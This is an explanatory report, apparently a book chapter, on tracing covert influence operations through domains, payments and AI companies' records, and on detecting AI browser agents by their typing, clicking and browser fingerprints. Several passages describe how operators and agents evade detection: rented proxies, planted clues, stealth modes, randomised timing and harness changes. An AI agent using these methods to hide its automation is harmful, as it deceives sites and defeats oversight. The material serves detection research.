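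The campaigns also split their work among small groups that promoted different narratives. A detector that looks for a shared message could find one of these groups and miss the others. Megan's network would be easier to find this way, since all forty-one accounts complain about the same thing.

To hide from such a detector, the accounts would have to complain less often. Suppose each of the forty-one accounts posts ten times a day, and 30% of those posts are complaints about electricity prices. The client gets 123 complaints a day. If the operators cut the share to 5% to blend in with ordinary users, they need 246 accounts to publish the same number of complaints. A language model can cheaply write the extra posts about recipes, football and night shifts, but the operators also have to register another 205 accounts and keep them all online.

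## Servers, payments and the records of AI companies

Hiding the firm's message among ordinary posts would take another 205 accounts like Megan Doyle's. Each needs an email address and an internet connection, and the fake news site they promote needs a domain and a server. The suppliers keep records of who ordered these things and who paid. US authorities used such records against two Russian operations in 2024, and AI companies now publish evidence from their own records of what operators asked a chatbot to do. Both kinds of record can expose an operation whose public text looks normal. But operators can rent other people's connections, plant false clues or run a model on their own computers. Outsiders also see very little of the best evidence.

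### From one website to the next

Suppose Megan and the other accounts promote a site called Buckeye Power News. An investigator who knows only its address can look up the domain with WHOIS, a tool that shows the registration date, the registrar that sold the domain and the nameservers that direct visitors to the site. Sometimes it also shows the owner. In Smith and colleagues' example, the domain fondfbr.ru belongs openly to the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organisation reportedly linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin. Megan's firm would probably pay a privacy service to hide its name.

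The investigator can then search passive DNS databases, which store the internet addresses that each domain has pointed to over time. These show which other sites have used the same server, even if Buckeye Power News has since moved. The site's security certificate may list other domains. The page's source code may contain a tracking code, such as the advertising ID that Google uses to identify which customer to pay. If a second site has the same ID, both probably earn money for the same customer. The investigator repeats these steps with every new site until one leads to a name, perhaps an old site that the firm registered before it became careful.

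Common features prove little by themselves. Suppose one domain in ten has the same registrar as Buckeye Power News, one in 20 has the same hosting company, and one in 1,000 has the same registration date. Among a million unrelated domains, about 100,000 would share the registrar, 5,000 the registrar and the host, and five all three. This calculation assumes that the features are independent, which isn't quite true because many registrars sell hosting along with domains. Unrelated sites can also share an internet address, since hosting companies put hundreds of customers on one server. Smith and colleagues therefore look for several features that recur across a group of sites.

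Investigators consider financial records among the clearest evidence of who controls an operation, because the source of money is harder to disguise than content. Anyone can follow transfers on a public blockchain, but investigators still have to connect a cryptocurrency wallet to a person. To trace bank and card payments, they usually need a court order, a cooperative company or a leak.

### Copied newspapers

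Doppelganger, a Russian operation that began in 2022, published articles on imitations of well-known news sites. One imitation used the address washingtonpost.pm, whereas the real newspaper uses washingtonpost.com (Salina Post, 2024). An analyst doesn't need to examine the prose on such a page, because the newspaper can confirm that it doesn't own the domain.

In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the operation's domains. An FBI affidavit named three Russian companies, Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog, and alleged that Russia's Presidential Administration directed them. The operation used influencers, AI-generated content, paid advertisements and fake accounts to send readers to the sites. It could keep rewording its posts, but they still had to direct readers to a website.

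The government based the seizures on laws against money laundering and trademark crime, so it didn't have to prove that any article was false or written by a machine. But an operator who loses a domain can buy another, which is much easier than rebuilding an audience. Seizures probably do the most damage when an operation has spent months getting readers used to one address.

CopyCop, the network that leaked its instructions in French articles, was also traceable through its hosting. In 2023, researchers at Clemson University connected an early site, DC Weekly, to John Mark Dougan partly because it shared a server with his other sites. This link didn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the articles.

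After the EU imposed sanctions on RT and Sputnik, the two Russian state outlets needed technical ways round the restrictions, but they also needed readers to recognise them. Smith and colleagues include these workarounds among their case studies. A copy of RT's site that still carries RT's name is easy to attribute, so investigators mostly have to find the new addresses quickly.

Telegram channels have no domain or public server to look up, so Smith and colleagues used records of which channels forwarded and mentioned one another. They describe channels that posed as local outlets for Ukrainian regions such as Zaporizhzhia and Dnipro and reposted the same stories as channels linked to Russia. These records are good evidence that the channels spread the same material, but much weaker evidence of common control than a shared bank account would be, because a sincere supporter of Russia could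 forward the same posts.

### The email addresses behind Meliorator

In July 2024 the US government seized two domains behind a network of fake accounts on X. The network ran on Meliorator, a program that used AI to help create and manage personas of various nationalities. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the warrants traced the accounts to a 2022 request by RT's deputy editor-in-chief.

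Each persona needed an email address to open an account on X. According to the Justice Department, the operators bought the domains mlrtr.com ("Meliorator" without its vowels) and otanmail.com from an American company and set up their own email servers. Controlling the domains let them create as many addresses as they wanted, which made it easy to register many accounts, but the shared domains also connected those accounts to one another.

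The buyer of the domains had provided email addresses and phone numbers, which investigators traced to a person they identified as Meliorator's lead developer. They could then follow a persona to its email address, the address to its domain, and the domain to its buyer. These links would have remained even if a language model had given every persona perfect English and a completely different style.

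SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) reports that the department searched 968 accounts but didn't seize them, and that X suspended them voluntarily. Payments again mattered legally as well as technically. In a statement reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *The US Justice Department Goes After Russian Bot Farms*, the department said that paying for the domains broke money laundering laws.

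A shared email domain is strong evidence that accounts are linked when the domain has no visible purpose except registering them. It isn't suspicious in itself, because thousands of innocent students use addresses from the same university. The case also doesn't show how many personas the investigators missed. An operator could avoid the link by opening each account with an address from a large public email service, though such services often ask for a phone number and limit how many addresses one customer can create. Megan's firm would have to do this for all its accounts, and a single lapse could connect dozens of them.

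### What an AI company can see

When an operator uses a commercial chatbot, the company behind it can keep the requests, the answers, the payment details and the internet addresses the operator connected from. The company can search social media for its model's answers, much as investigators matched a Russian officer's searches for "some hundred sheets" to Guccifer 2.0's first post. It may also see drafts and office documents that the operator never meant to publish.

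OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) includes the case of a Russian operation on Telegram that OpenAI called Bad Grammar. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write short political comments in Russian and English and to debug a program that posted on Telegram. The operation's English was poor, so investigators had surface tells as well as OpenAI's records.

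Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the operations in that first group relied on AI text alone. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI could increase the volume of posts and improve translations, but couldn't solve the harder problem of getting credible-looking content in front of people.

Internal documents can be more revealing than posts. KPBS (2025) reported on Sneer Review, an operation that OpenAI linked to China. The operators had used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they set up and ran the network. OpenAI found that the accounts' public behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. This match is better evidence than the review alone, because employees may exaggerate in a performance review but can't easily make hundreds of old posts fit a false account.

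An AI company's records can also help identify a campaign whose opinions are common. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that operators from China had tried to exploit American concerns about energy prices and data centres, though it found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Many real people in Ohio share Megan's complaint about electricity prices, so her opinion can't distinguish her from them. The company's records could do so if they included a request to write the complaint in the voice of an invented nurse.

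### A think tank made from other people's work

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation from August 2026 in which ChatGPT wrote only part of the text. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for posts mostly in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel whose index of countries' "sovereignty" favoured Russia.

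OpenAI's investigation began with these posts and led to the institute's website, whose articles OpenAI's models had not generated. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A detector of machine text should correctly label most of them as human writing, so a search for the original articles would be much more useful.

The operation also published the kind of mistake that its operators had told ChatGPT to avoid. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call a coalition of red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. The phrase was probably a bad machine translation from a Slavic language. One operator had used ChatGPT to make the logo for a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet and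 promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A better model can remove such mistakes only from the text that operators give it.

Some real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine from its records how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation against which a text detector would have been even less useful. OpenAI called it Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The center published research about the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the Russians hired researchers and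 paid their salaries under Clark's name. The center published more than 60 articles.

Many of these articles contained original research. The employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they worked in good faith. A detector that labelled an article as human would be correct. Stylometry might even identify the employee who wrote it, but that employee couldn't name the real employer.

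The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, explains that OpenAI thought the Russians probably controlled the center, rather than merely working for it or watching it, because the reports discussed wages, hiring and firing.

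Antoniuk reports that the campaign's operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government publicly denied. A detector might have flagged the script, but the public heard it as a recording.

The operators also claimed that they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, to ask them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. The claim needed checking because the operators took credit elsewhere for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating it had yet given.

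OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for some activities that others had already linked to Politology. Neither fact is strong evidence that Politology was responsible, because a competitor or contractor might ask the same questions, and operators who take credit for other people's work may have done the same with Politology's.

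### Bogus Bylines

The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names at about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails offering them to editors. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. But editors couldn't have relied on a detector, because many honest freelancers also use a chatbot to polish their English.

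They could have checked the journalists instead. One of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, described himself as an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's public information about his account showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", while Instagram placed his account in Iran. These labels gave an editor good reason to ask for a video call and the names of previous employers. They didn't prove that Hoskins was fake, since an American can travel to Iran and a VPN can make a location label wrong.

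The operation's articles did better than its social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on its scale and the comments 2. One outlet that published the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the comments drew few likes, views or replies.

| Case | What the operators mainly used ChatGPT for | Other text in the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar, 2024 | Political comments and code for a posting program | Poor English in public comments |
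| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts that promoted a website | Articles copied from real academics |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Reports to a superior | Research by employees who didn't know whom they worked for |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Polishing articles and emails to editors | Comments that drew little attention |

OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but could not identify the company. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also did not identify who had paid the French advertising agency. It knew more about the Iranian propagandists only because they had told Claude where they worked. An AI company sees what its customer types, and the customer may have no reason to mention who ordered the work.

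### Two invoices from Madrid

Payment records can help with this. All Eyes On Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) began with two invoices for ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost a little over €20 a month each and were billed to a residential address in Madrid. The investigators searched for other accounts that used the two email addresses on the invoices, and those accounts led them to Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic.

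They gave the information to OpenAI, which connected the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended them. The users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews and done research. There would be no good reason for a filter for harmful requests to block this, because a journalist or a student might ask for exactly the same things. OpenAI had a reason to look at the accounts because of the invoice.

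The name on an invoice can still be false. One of the ChatGPT invoices was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in the Central African Republic. Media outlets connected to Politology had run a smear campaign against him, so an investigator who trusted the billing name would have accused the campaign's victim. The reused email addresses were more reliable because they led to several other accounts with the same user.

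A leak supplied evidence about who was paying for the wider network. According to Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine*, someone anonymously sent an African news outlet 76 internal documents totalling 1,431 pages, including accounting records. Reporters found that the network had set aside €7.3 million for disinformation. All Eyes On Wagner, which took part in the investigation, says the documents showed that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken control of Politology's operations and money. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have learned this from a request to summarise the news.

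The invoices don't settle who ran Dark Clark, though. Lautman notes that the investigation didn't establish any connection between Tevosyan's accounts and that operation.

### Rented connections

Operators in several of these cases used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They were still identifiable because they wrote in Russian or Persian and described their work. A more careful operator could write in English and reveal less.

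Residential proxies make traffic look more ordinary by routing it through home internet connections, sometimes without the residents' knowledge. If Megan's operators rent one in Ohio, X records a login from an Ohio household. If they give each account its own proxy, X's records no longer show the rented server that linked all forty-one accounts. The operators must then pay for forty-one connections and keep them separate, and the proxy company may still have one customer record for all of them.

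Shared connections also produce false positives. Mobile phone companies often put many customers behind one internet address, and a union office or student residence may do the same. If a platform suspended every account that shared an address with one of Megan's, it could suspend the accounts of her real neighbours.

Smith and colleagues describe several ways operators can keep investigators from tracing or seizing their servers and domains. Operators can use "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints and official requests, or register domains on a blockchain, where no ordinary registrar can redirect them to the FBI. They may also create infrastructure quickly and abandon it before anyone can study it.

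### Planted clues

Technical evidence can mislead investigators as badly as a fake Russian accent. In February 2018 malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. One of its files contained a header, a hidden record of the tools used to build it, that matched the one in a program by the North Korean group Lazarus. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the rest of the file had been built with newer tools than the header recorded. Someone had copied the header, apparently to implicate North Korea.

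Researchers at another company, FireEye, traced servers the hackers had used in preparation to a domain from the 2016 hacking of American state election boards. In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's GRU over the attack FireEye was investigating and others. The header was misleading because anyone with a copy of the North Korean program could reproduce it, whereas the hackers had actually used the servers.

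This difference also applies to websites. Anyone can copy the advertising ID from the source code of Buckeye Power News and paste it into another site. Megan's firm could put a competitor's ID on its own page, and an investigator who relied on it would blame the competitor. Registering a domain at the same time as the competitor, or using the same hosting company, is almost as easy. It is much harder to make a bank's records show that the competitor paid for the server, though a stolen card could do it.

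AI can make it easier to plant a clue when the difficult part is technical knowledge, but it can't by itself give an operator access to somebody else's bank account or to years of login records at X.

### Models that leave no provider record

Because CopyCop's operator could run his Llama model on his own computers, Meta had no prompts to examine. An investigator could still look for the server, the websites and the money.

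Operators can also split their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before, also ran an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. If one company sees the operator draft posts and another sees the code for posting them, neither may see enough to recognise the operation. The report also describes users who asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

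OpenAI had exposed about 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years by October 2026, so many operators evidently still found commercial models worth the risk. This count includes only operations OpenAI caught, so it doesn't show what share of operators use its models or how many use private ones. As open-weight models improve, operators lose less by avoiding commercial chatbots, but they also lose the convenience of using them for office work. Dark Clark's records would have been revealing even if all the public text had come from a private model.

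### Did the bots go quiet?

If fake accounts depend on a particular data centre, a power cut there might reveal them. Many people reasoned this way after Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres between 7 and 11 October 2026. Six of the most widely shared posts about supposedly silenced AfD, MAGA and Reform UK accounts together had 6.3 million views.

The most cited chart came from Cloudflare, which helps websites handle their traffic. It showed automated visits from Yandex's computers falling to 0.4% of a recent high. Graphika points out that most of this traffic comes from the program that reads websites for Yandex's search engine. The chart didn't count social media accounts. One version nonetheless had Reform UK's logo beside the chart and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed.

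Graphika compared activity in pro-AfD communities on Sunday 11 October with the Sunday before. Posts fell from 42,040 to 40,365, or 4%, and active accounts from 1,037 to 1,022. Over the previous 11 weeks, Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities in the claims had lost their active accounts or heaviest posters, and the clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

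This refutes the claim of a collapse, but it doesn't rule out that some Russian accounts took part. If accounts in the damaged data centres had written 10% of the posts, losing them would have reduced the total from 42,040 to about 37,800, a change well within the normal range. The number of accounts is more informative, because losing a tenth of them would have removed about 104, and the actual decline was 15. Even so, the strikes could reveal only accounts that needed Yandex's machines, and an operator in Russia may use phones, VPNs or rented servers abroad that would keep working.

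A better test would be to list the suspected accounts before looking at what they did during the outage, because when dozens of people search old charts for any dip after a dramatic event, they will usually find one. If the listed accounts all stopped within minutes of the failure and resumed when power returned, while similar accounts carried on, that would be good evidence of a common dependency.

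### Who holds the evidence

The most useful records are spread among companies with different rules and different reasons to cooperate.

| Record | Who holds it | What an outsider can usually see in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Registrar | Date, registrar and nameservers, but seldom the owner |
| Hosting history | Hosting company and DNS databases | Past internet addresses, often for a fee |
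| Sign-up emails and logins | Social media platform | At most a general location label |
| Payments | Banks and payment companies | Public blockchain transfers, but not card or bank records |
| Requests to a chatbot | AI company | What the company chooses to publish |

Independent researchers have lost access to much of the data they once used. European privacy rules led domain registrars to hide the names of most private domain owners from 2018. Smith and colleagues report that platforms' restrictions on automated data collection in 2024 and 2025 made independent investigations harder. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for searching public posts, in August 2024.

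Outsiders now have more access to platform data. The location labels on X and Instagram show any reader a little of what only the platforms knew before. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has also let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to the EU. They might use it to study groups of accounts with the same sign-up pattern. But approval takes time, and a researcher who sees Megan's posts today can't simply ask X for her login address.

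Like Facebook when it attributed Secondary Infektion, AI companies can now see evidence that nobody else can check, and they decide what to publish. The three articles on Dark Clark by Johnson, Antoniuk and Huo (2026), including *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, all report the findings of one OpenAI investigation, so they don't independently confirm those findings. The official denials and press stories in Latin America confirm that the false claims spread, but they don't show who wrote the internal reports.

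This may matter more as courts get involved. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia to challenge regulators' decisions and account bans in court. A judge may want more than a company's statement that a cluster "very likely" originated in Russia. OpenAI says it shared information on its October cases with the authorities, who may be able to demand payment and hosting records that neither OpenAI nor the public can see.

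An outside researcher can find the server behind Buckeye Power News in a few minutes. To learn whether someone used ChatGPT to write Megan's posts, the researcher has to persuade OpenAI to check its records, and OpenAI will find nothing if the firm used its own copy of Llama.

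## Recognising AI agents that visit websites

A firm that runs Llama on its own computers leaves no chatbot records to check, but its agents must visit X to post as Megan Doyle, and X can measure each visit. Website owners have long used such measurements to tell programs from people. In experiments published in 2026, researchers could still recognise almost every AI agent they tried, mostly from how it typed, scrolled and clicked, or from odd settings in its browser. But an agent's developer can change many of these signs in a routine software update. A digital signature can prove an agent's identity, but it only helps when the operator wants websites to recognise the agent.

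### What a website can observe

Suppose the firm connects its model to Chrome on an office laptop and instructs it to log in as Megan and answer comments. X first receives the laptop's network address. Chrome and X then agree on an encryption method in an exchange called the TLS handshake, during which Chrome sends a list of the methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so a site can use the list as a fingerprint, a set of features that distinguishes one program from others. Chrome next sends the request headers, including the User-Agent, which names the browser and operating system. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores, and record key presses, scrolling and mouse movements.

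Headers are easy to fake because the visiting program writes them itself. Even genuine headers can mislead. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new MacBook with Apple's own M5 chip, whose browser identifies it as an Intel Mac. Browsers send generic values like this to protect users' privacy.

Van Boxem and colleagues looked for headers that no up-to-date browser would send, and for visitors that never requested the favicon, the small icon on a browser tab. On about 4.6 million requests, their method caught 67.7% of bot traffic with a false positive rate of 3%. If bots make 57% of requests, about 97% of the requests it flags come from bots. But the method catches programs that imitate a browser badly. The firm's laptop runs a real copy of Chrome, which sends a current header and requests the icon whether a person or a model chooses the next click.

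Network addresses and TLS handshakes have the same weakness. An agent in a company's data centre often connects from an address that is publicly known to belong to a hosting provider. An agent on its user's own computer connects from the user's address, and Chrome handles the encryption as usual. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents, several older automation programs and human visitors to websites they had built, and recorded 1,383 visits. Classifiers trained to identify the visitor had an F1 score of 0.54 using only network addresses and 0.42 using only TLS handshakes. The TLS classifier always identified ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, but it often failed to identify local agents because several of them shared a TLS fingerprint with the human visitors.

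An ordinary browser on the user's computer should also report the user's own screen, fonts and time zone. But agents' browsers often differ from ordinary ones in minor settings, so browser properties identified agents better than addresses and handshakes did in the experiments below.

### How much traffic is automated

In early June 2026, bots made 57.2% of the web page requests that Cloudflare measured, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). The share was 92.8% in Gibraltar and 76.3% in Singapore. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected bots to overtake people until the end of 2027.

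Other companies disagree about when this happened. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French technology group Thales put bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 and dated the crossover to 2023. Each company sees only part of the web, and there is no standard way to count.

Bots' share of requests is also very different from their share of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, one of the company's specialists points out that Cloudflare's figure includes the crawlers that search engines have used for decades. Another says that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. If 15 people each open one page and a sixteenth asks an agent that opens 20, bots make 20 of the 35 requests, or 57%, although a person prompted every request.

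The programs that count automated traffic also make mistakes. Osmonbekov notes that they can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, so they may mistake an agent that behaves like a person for one. A University of Bamberg study that Osmonbekov cites also found that detection systems wrongly hindered between 7% and 15% of real traffic.

Agents like the one on the firm's laptop account for only a small part of this traffic. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to collecting AI training data. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, but training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. The base rate for a detector of such agents is therefore far below 57%, though its exact value is unknown.

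### Typing, scrolling and clicking

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether behaviour could expose agents that use real browsers. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and writing in a forum. Seven agents completed about 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did every task three times. Each visitor had a private copy of the site at a random address, so stray crawlers couldn't contaminate the data.

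The researchers trained one classifier on 418 browser features and another on 50 behavioural features to identify whether a visitor was a person or one of the seven agents, and which agent it was. The F1 score was 0.82 for browser features and 0.999 for behaviour. The browser score was lower because three of the agents had identical browser fingerprints on a Mac. Even 0.82 may overstate how well a site could use browser features to distinguish agents from their own users, because the students in the study used their own computers while the agents ran on other machines.

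The behavioural classifier did so well because most of the agents entered text in ways that people rarely do.

| Agent | How it entered text | Average gap between keystrokes |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas (OpenAI) and Comet (Perplexity) | Pasted it with a software command | None |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Pasted it with Ctrl+V | None |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Filled the whole field at once, or typed when instructed to | Under 1 millisecond |
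| Manus (Meta) | Typed it | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Browser Use (open source) | Typed it | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Skyvern (open source) | Filled in all but the last 20 characters, then typed those | 9.5 milliseconds |

Browser Use also held each key down for about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a 200-character complaint from Megan takes about three seconds to type. A person who types 40 words a minute needs about a minute, and the gaps between keys vary much more. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

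A person moves the mouse pointer across the page to click a button, but the agents' pointers appeared directly on it. The agents also scrolled abruptly. Some jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, probably because they had found it in the page's code. Others moved down in short hops, which fits an agent that looks at one screenshot after another.

These differences are large, but the score of 0.999 comes from tasks the classifier had already seen. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the errors may have confused one agent with another, which matters less to a site owner who only wants to know whether a visitor is human. Adding the browser features raised the score to at least 0.93. Real websites have far more than three kinds of task, so an owner would probably need examples from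 their own site.

Fifty-six undergraduates are also a narrow sample of human behaviour. A password manager fills in a form instantly, and someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may never move a mouse. A site that treated either behaviour as proof of an agent would block people, many of them disabled.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so they probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven, but the comparison favours it, because the researchers had trained it on those seven agents and Cloudflare offers the free tools mainly to stop crawlers.

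### Stealth settings that backfire

Fayolle and colleagues protected their test sites with a wider range of defences, including two kinds of CAPTCHA and a puzzle that takes computing time to solve. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence. The researchers' own classifier could still recognise both agents, so the websites had useful evidence that the standard defences did not use.

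Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to hide automation, but in this study it often made them easier to detect. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, let Crawl4AI and Browser Use through in their ordinary modes and stopped both in stealth mode.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed the browser version in its header, but a script on the page could read the version another way and compare the two. It also falsely indicated that it had arrived through a link on another website, and it reported a notification permission value that browsers don't normally use. A reputation service classed 98% of Browser Use's addresses in stealth mode as belonging to hosting companies, compared with only 2% in its ordinary cloud mode, which used home internet connections.

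An agent that leaves Chrome's settings alone looks like millions of other Chrome users. If it changes several of them, each new value has to fit all the others, and a single mismatch can make the agent unique. Stealth mode sometimes helped, though. One of Cloudflare's tools blocked Crawl4AI in ordinary mode but let it through in stealth mode.

The classifier that Fayolle and colleagues trained on browser properties reached an F1 of 0.93, and adding network addresses and TLS handshakes raised this to 0.99. Cloud agents were especially easy to recognise because each company runs them on similar machines. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, while Skyvern reported 32 cores. But all the human visits came from two Linux laptops, and the researchers randomly split repeated visits from the same few set-ups between training and testing. The classifier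 may partly have memorised those set-ups. The experiment can't show how often the classifier would mistake a person using a different computer for an agent.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

Once a site's owner knows that a visitor is an agent, the owner may try to find out which model controls it. An investigator could use the model's identity to connect accounts. A criminal who controls a web page could use it to choose hidden instructions known to fool that model.

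In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser and carries out its actions. A script recorded what the models did as they answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. The paper's headline result, an F1 of 96%, is for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to recognise on one set of questions. The average score across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing.

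Most of the identifying information came from timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays to disguise this timing made a classifier trained on ordinary visits much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on where the model clicked and how often it used the keyboard or followed links. Instructing every model to follow the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. In one shopping test, this cut the classifier's F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

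Retraining a detector requires labelled examples of visits with the same disguise. A website's owner can produce these for any public agent by running it a few hundred times. Nobody outside Megan's firm can run its private software, so a site would first have to identify some of the software's visits by other means.

The classifier failed when the harness changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the test with six models and two harnesses. When they trained on one harness and tested on the other, the F1 was between 0.10 and 0.21, while guessing would give about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had therefore learned how a model behaves in a particular harness, which doesn't carry over to a new one. It also transferred poorly between websites. A classifier trained on all the Wikipedia visits scored only 30% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon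 scored 26% on Wikipedia.

The researchers also removed each model from the training data in turn, to test whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. For most models the AUROC was above 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of questions. Seed 2.0 Lite, which was easy to recognise when it was in the training data, scored as low as 0.38 when it was left out. A score below 0.5 means the classifier tended to rate the new model as more familiar than the ones it had trained on.

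Agents are even harder to recognise on short visits. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and key presses, and 0.72 after a hundred. If Megan's agent logs in, pastes one reply and leaves, X may record too few events to recognise it.

### Signs that can change with an update

Much of this evidence comes from choices the harness's programmers made, so they could remove it without a better model. Wang and colleagues found the rule about the last 20 characters in Skyvern's published code. Browser Use's code set an 18-millisecond pause between keys, though the actual pauses were shorter because the browser processed the key presses in bursts. A programmer could replace either rule with pauses copied from real typing and add a curved path for the mouse. The agent would then take a minute to type a reply instead of three seconds, but forty-one agents can type at the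 same time.

Some tells changed during the experiments, although nobody was trying to evade detection. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study, probably because OpenAI updated the software. Claude for Chrome switched from filling fields to typing when the forum task asked visitors not to paste.

The failures of stealth mode suggest that many developers have not yet taken enough care to disguise their agents convincingly. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that agents in their default settings were trying to evade detection, so near-perfect scores against those agents are weak evidence of how well detection would work against a determined opponent. Website owners can keep up with popular agents by testing each new version, but they can't do this with private software, and an operation like Megan's has good reason to write its own.

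### Signed requests

Many sites want to admit some agents and exclude others. The User-Agent line is little use for this, because any program can send the name "Googlebot". Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove which service it belongs to. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 draft.

The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short piece of data containing the name of the site, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. A program without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so it can't easily pass itself off as the agent.

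Someone who intercepts a signature could still reuse it. If it covers only the site's name, it works for any page on that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page's address, which limits reuse to that page.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from the published address signed the request, but not who that person is or whether the agent is harmless. Megan's firm could register a domain, publish a key and sign every request. If X then blocked that address, the firm could open another. The draft includes no measures to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

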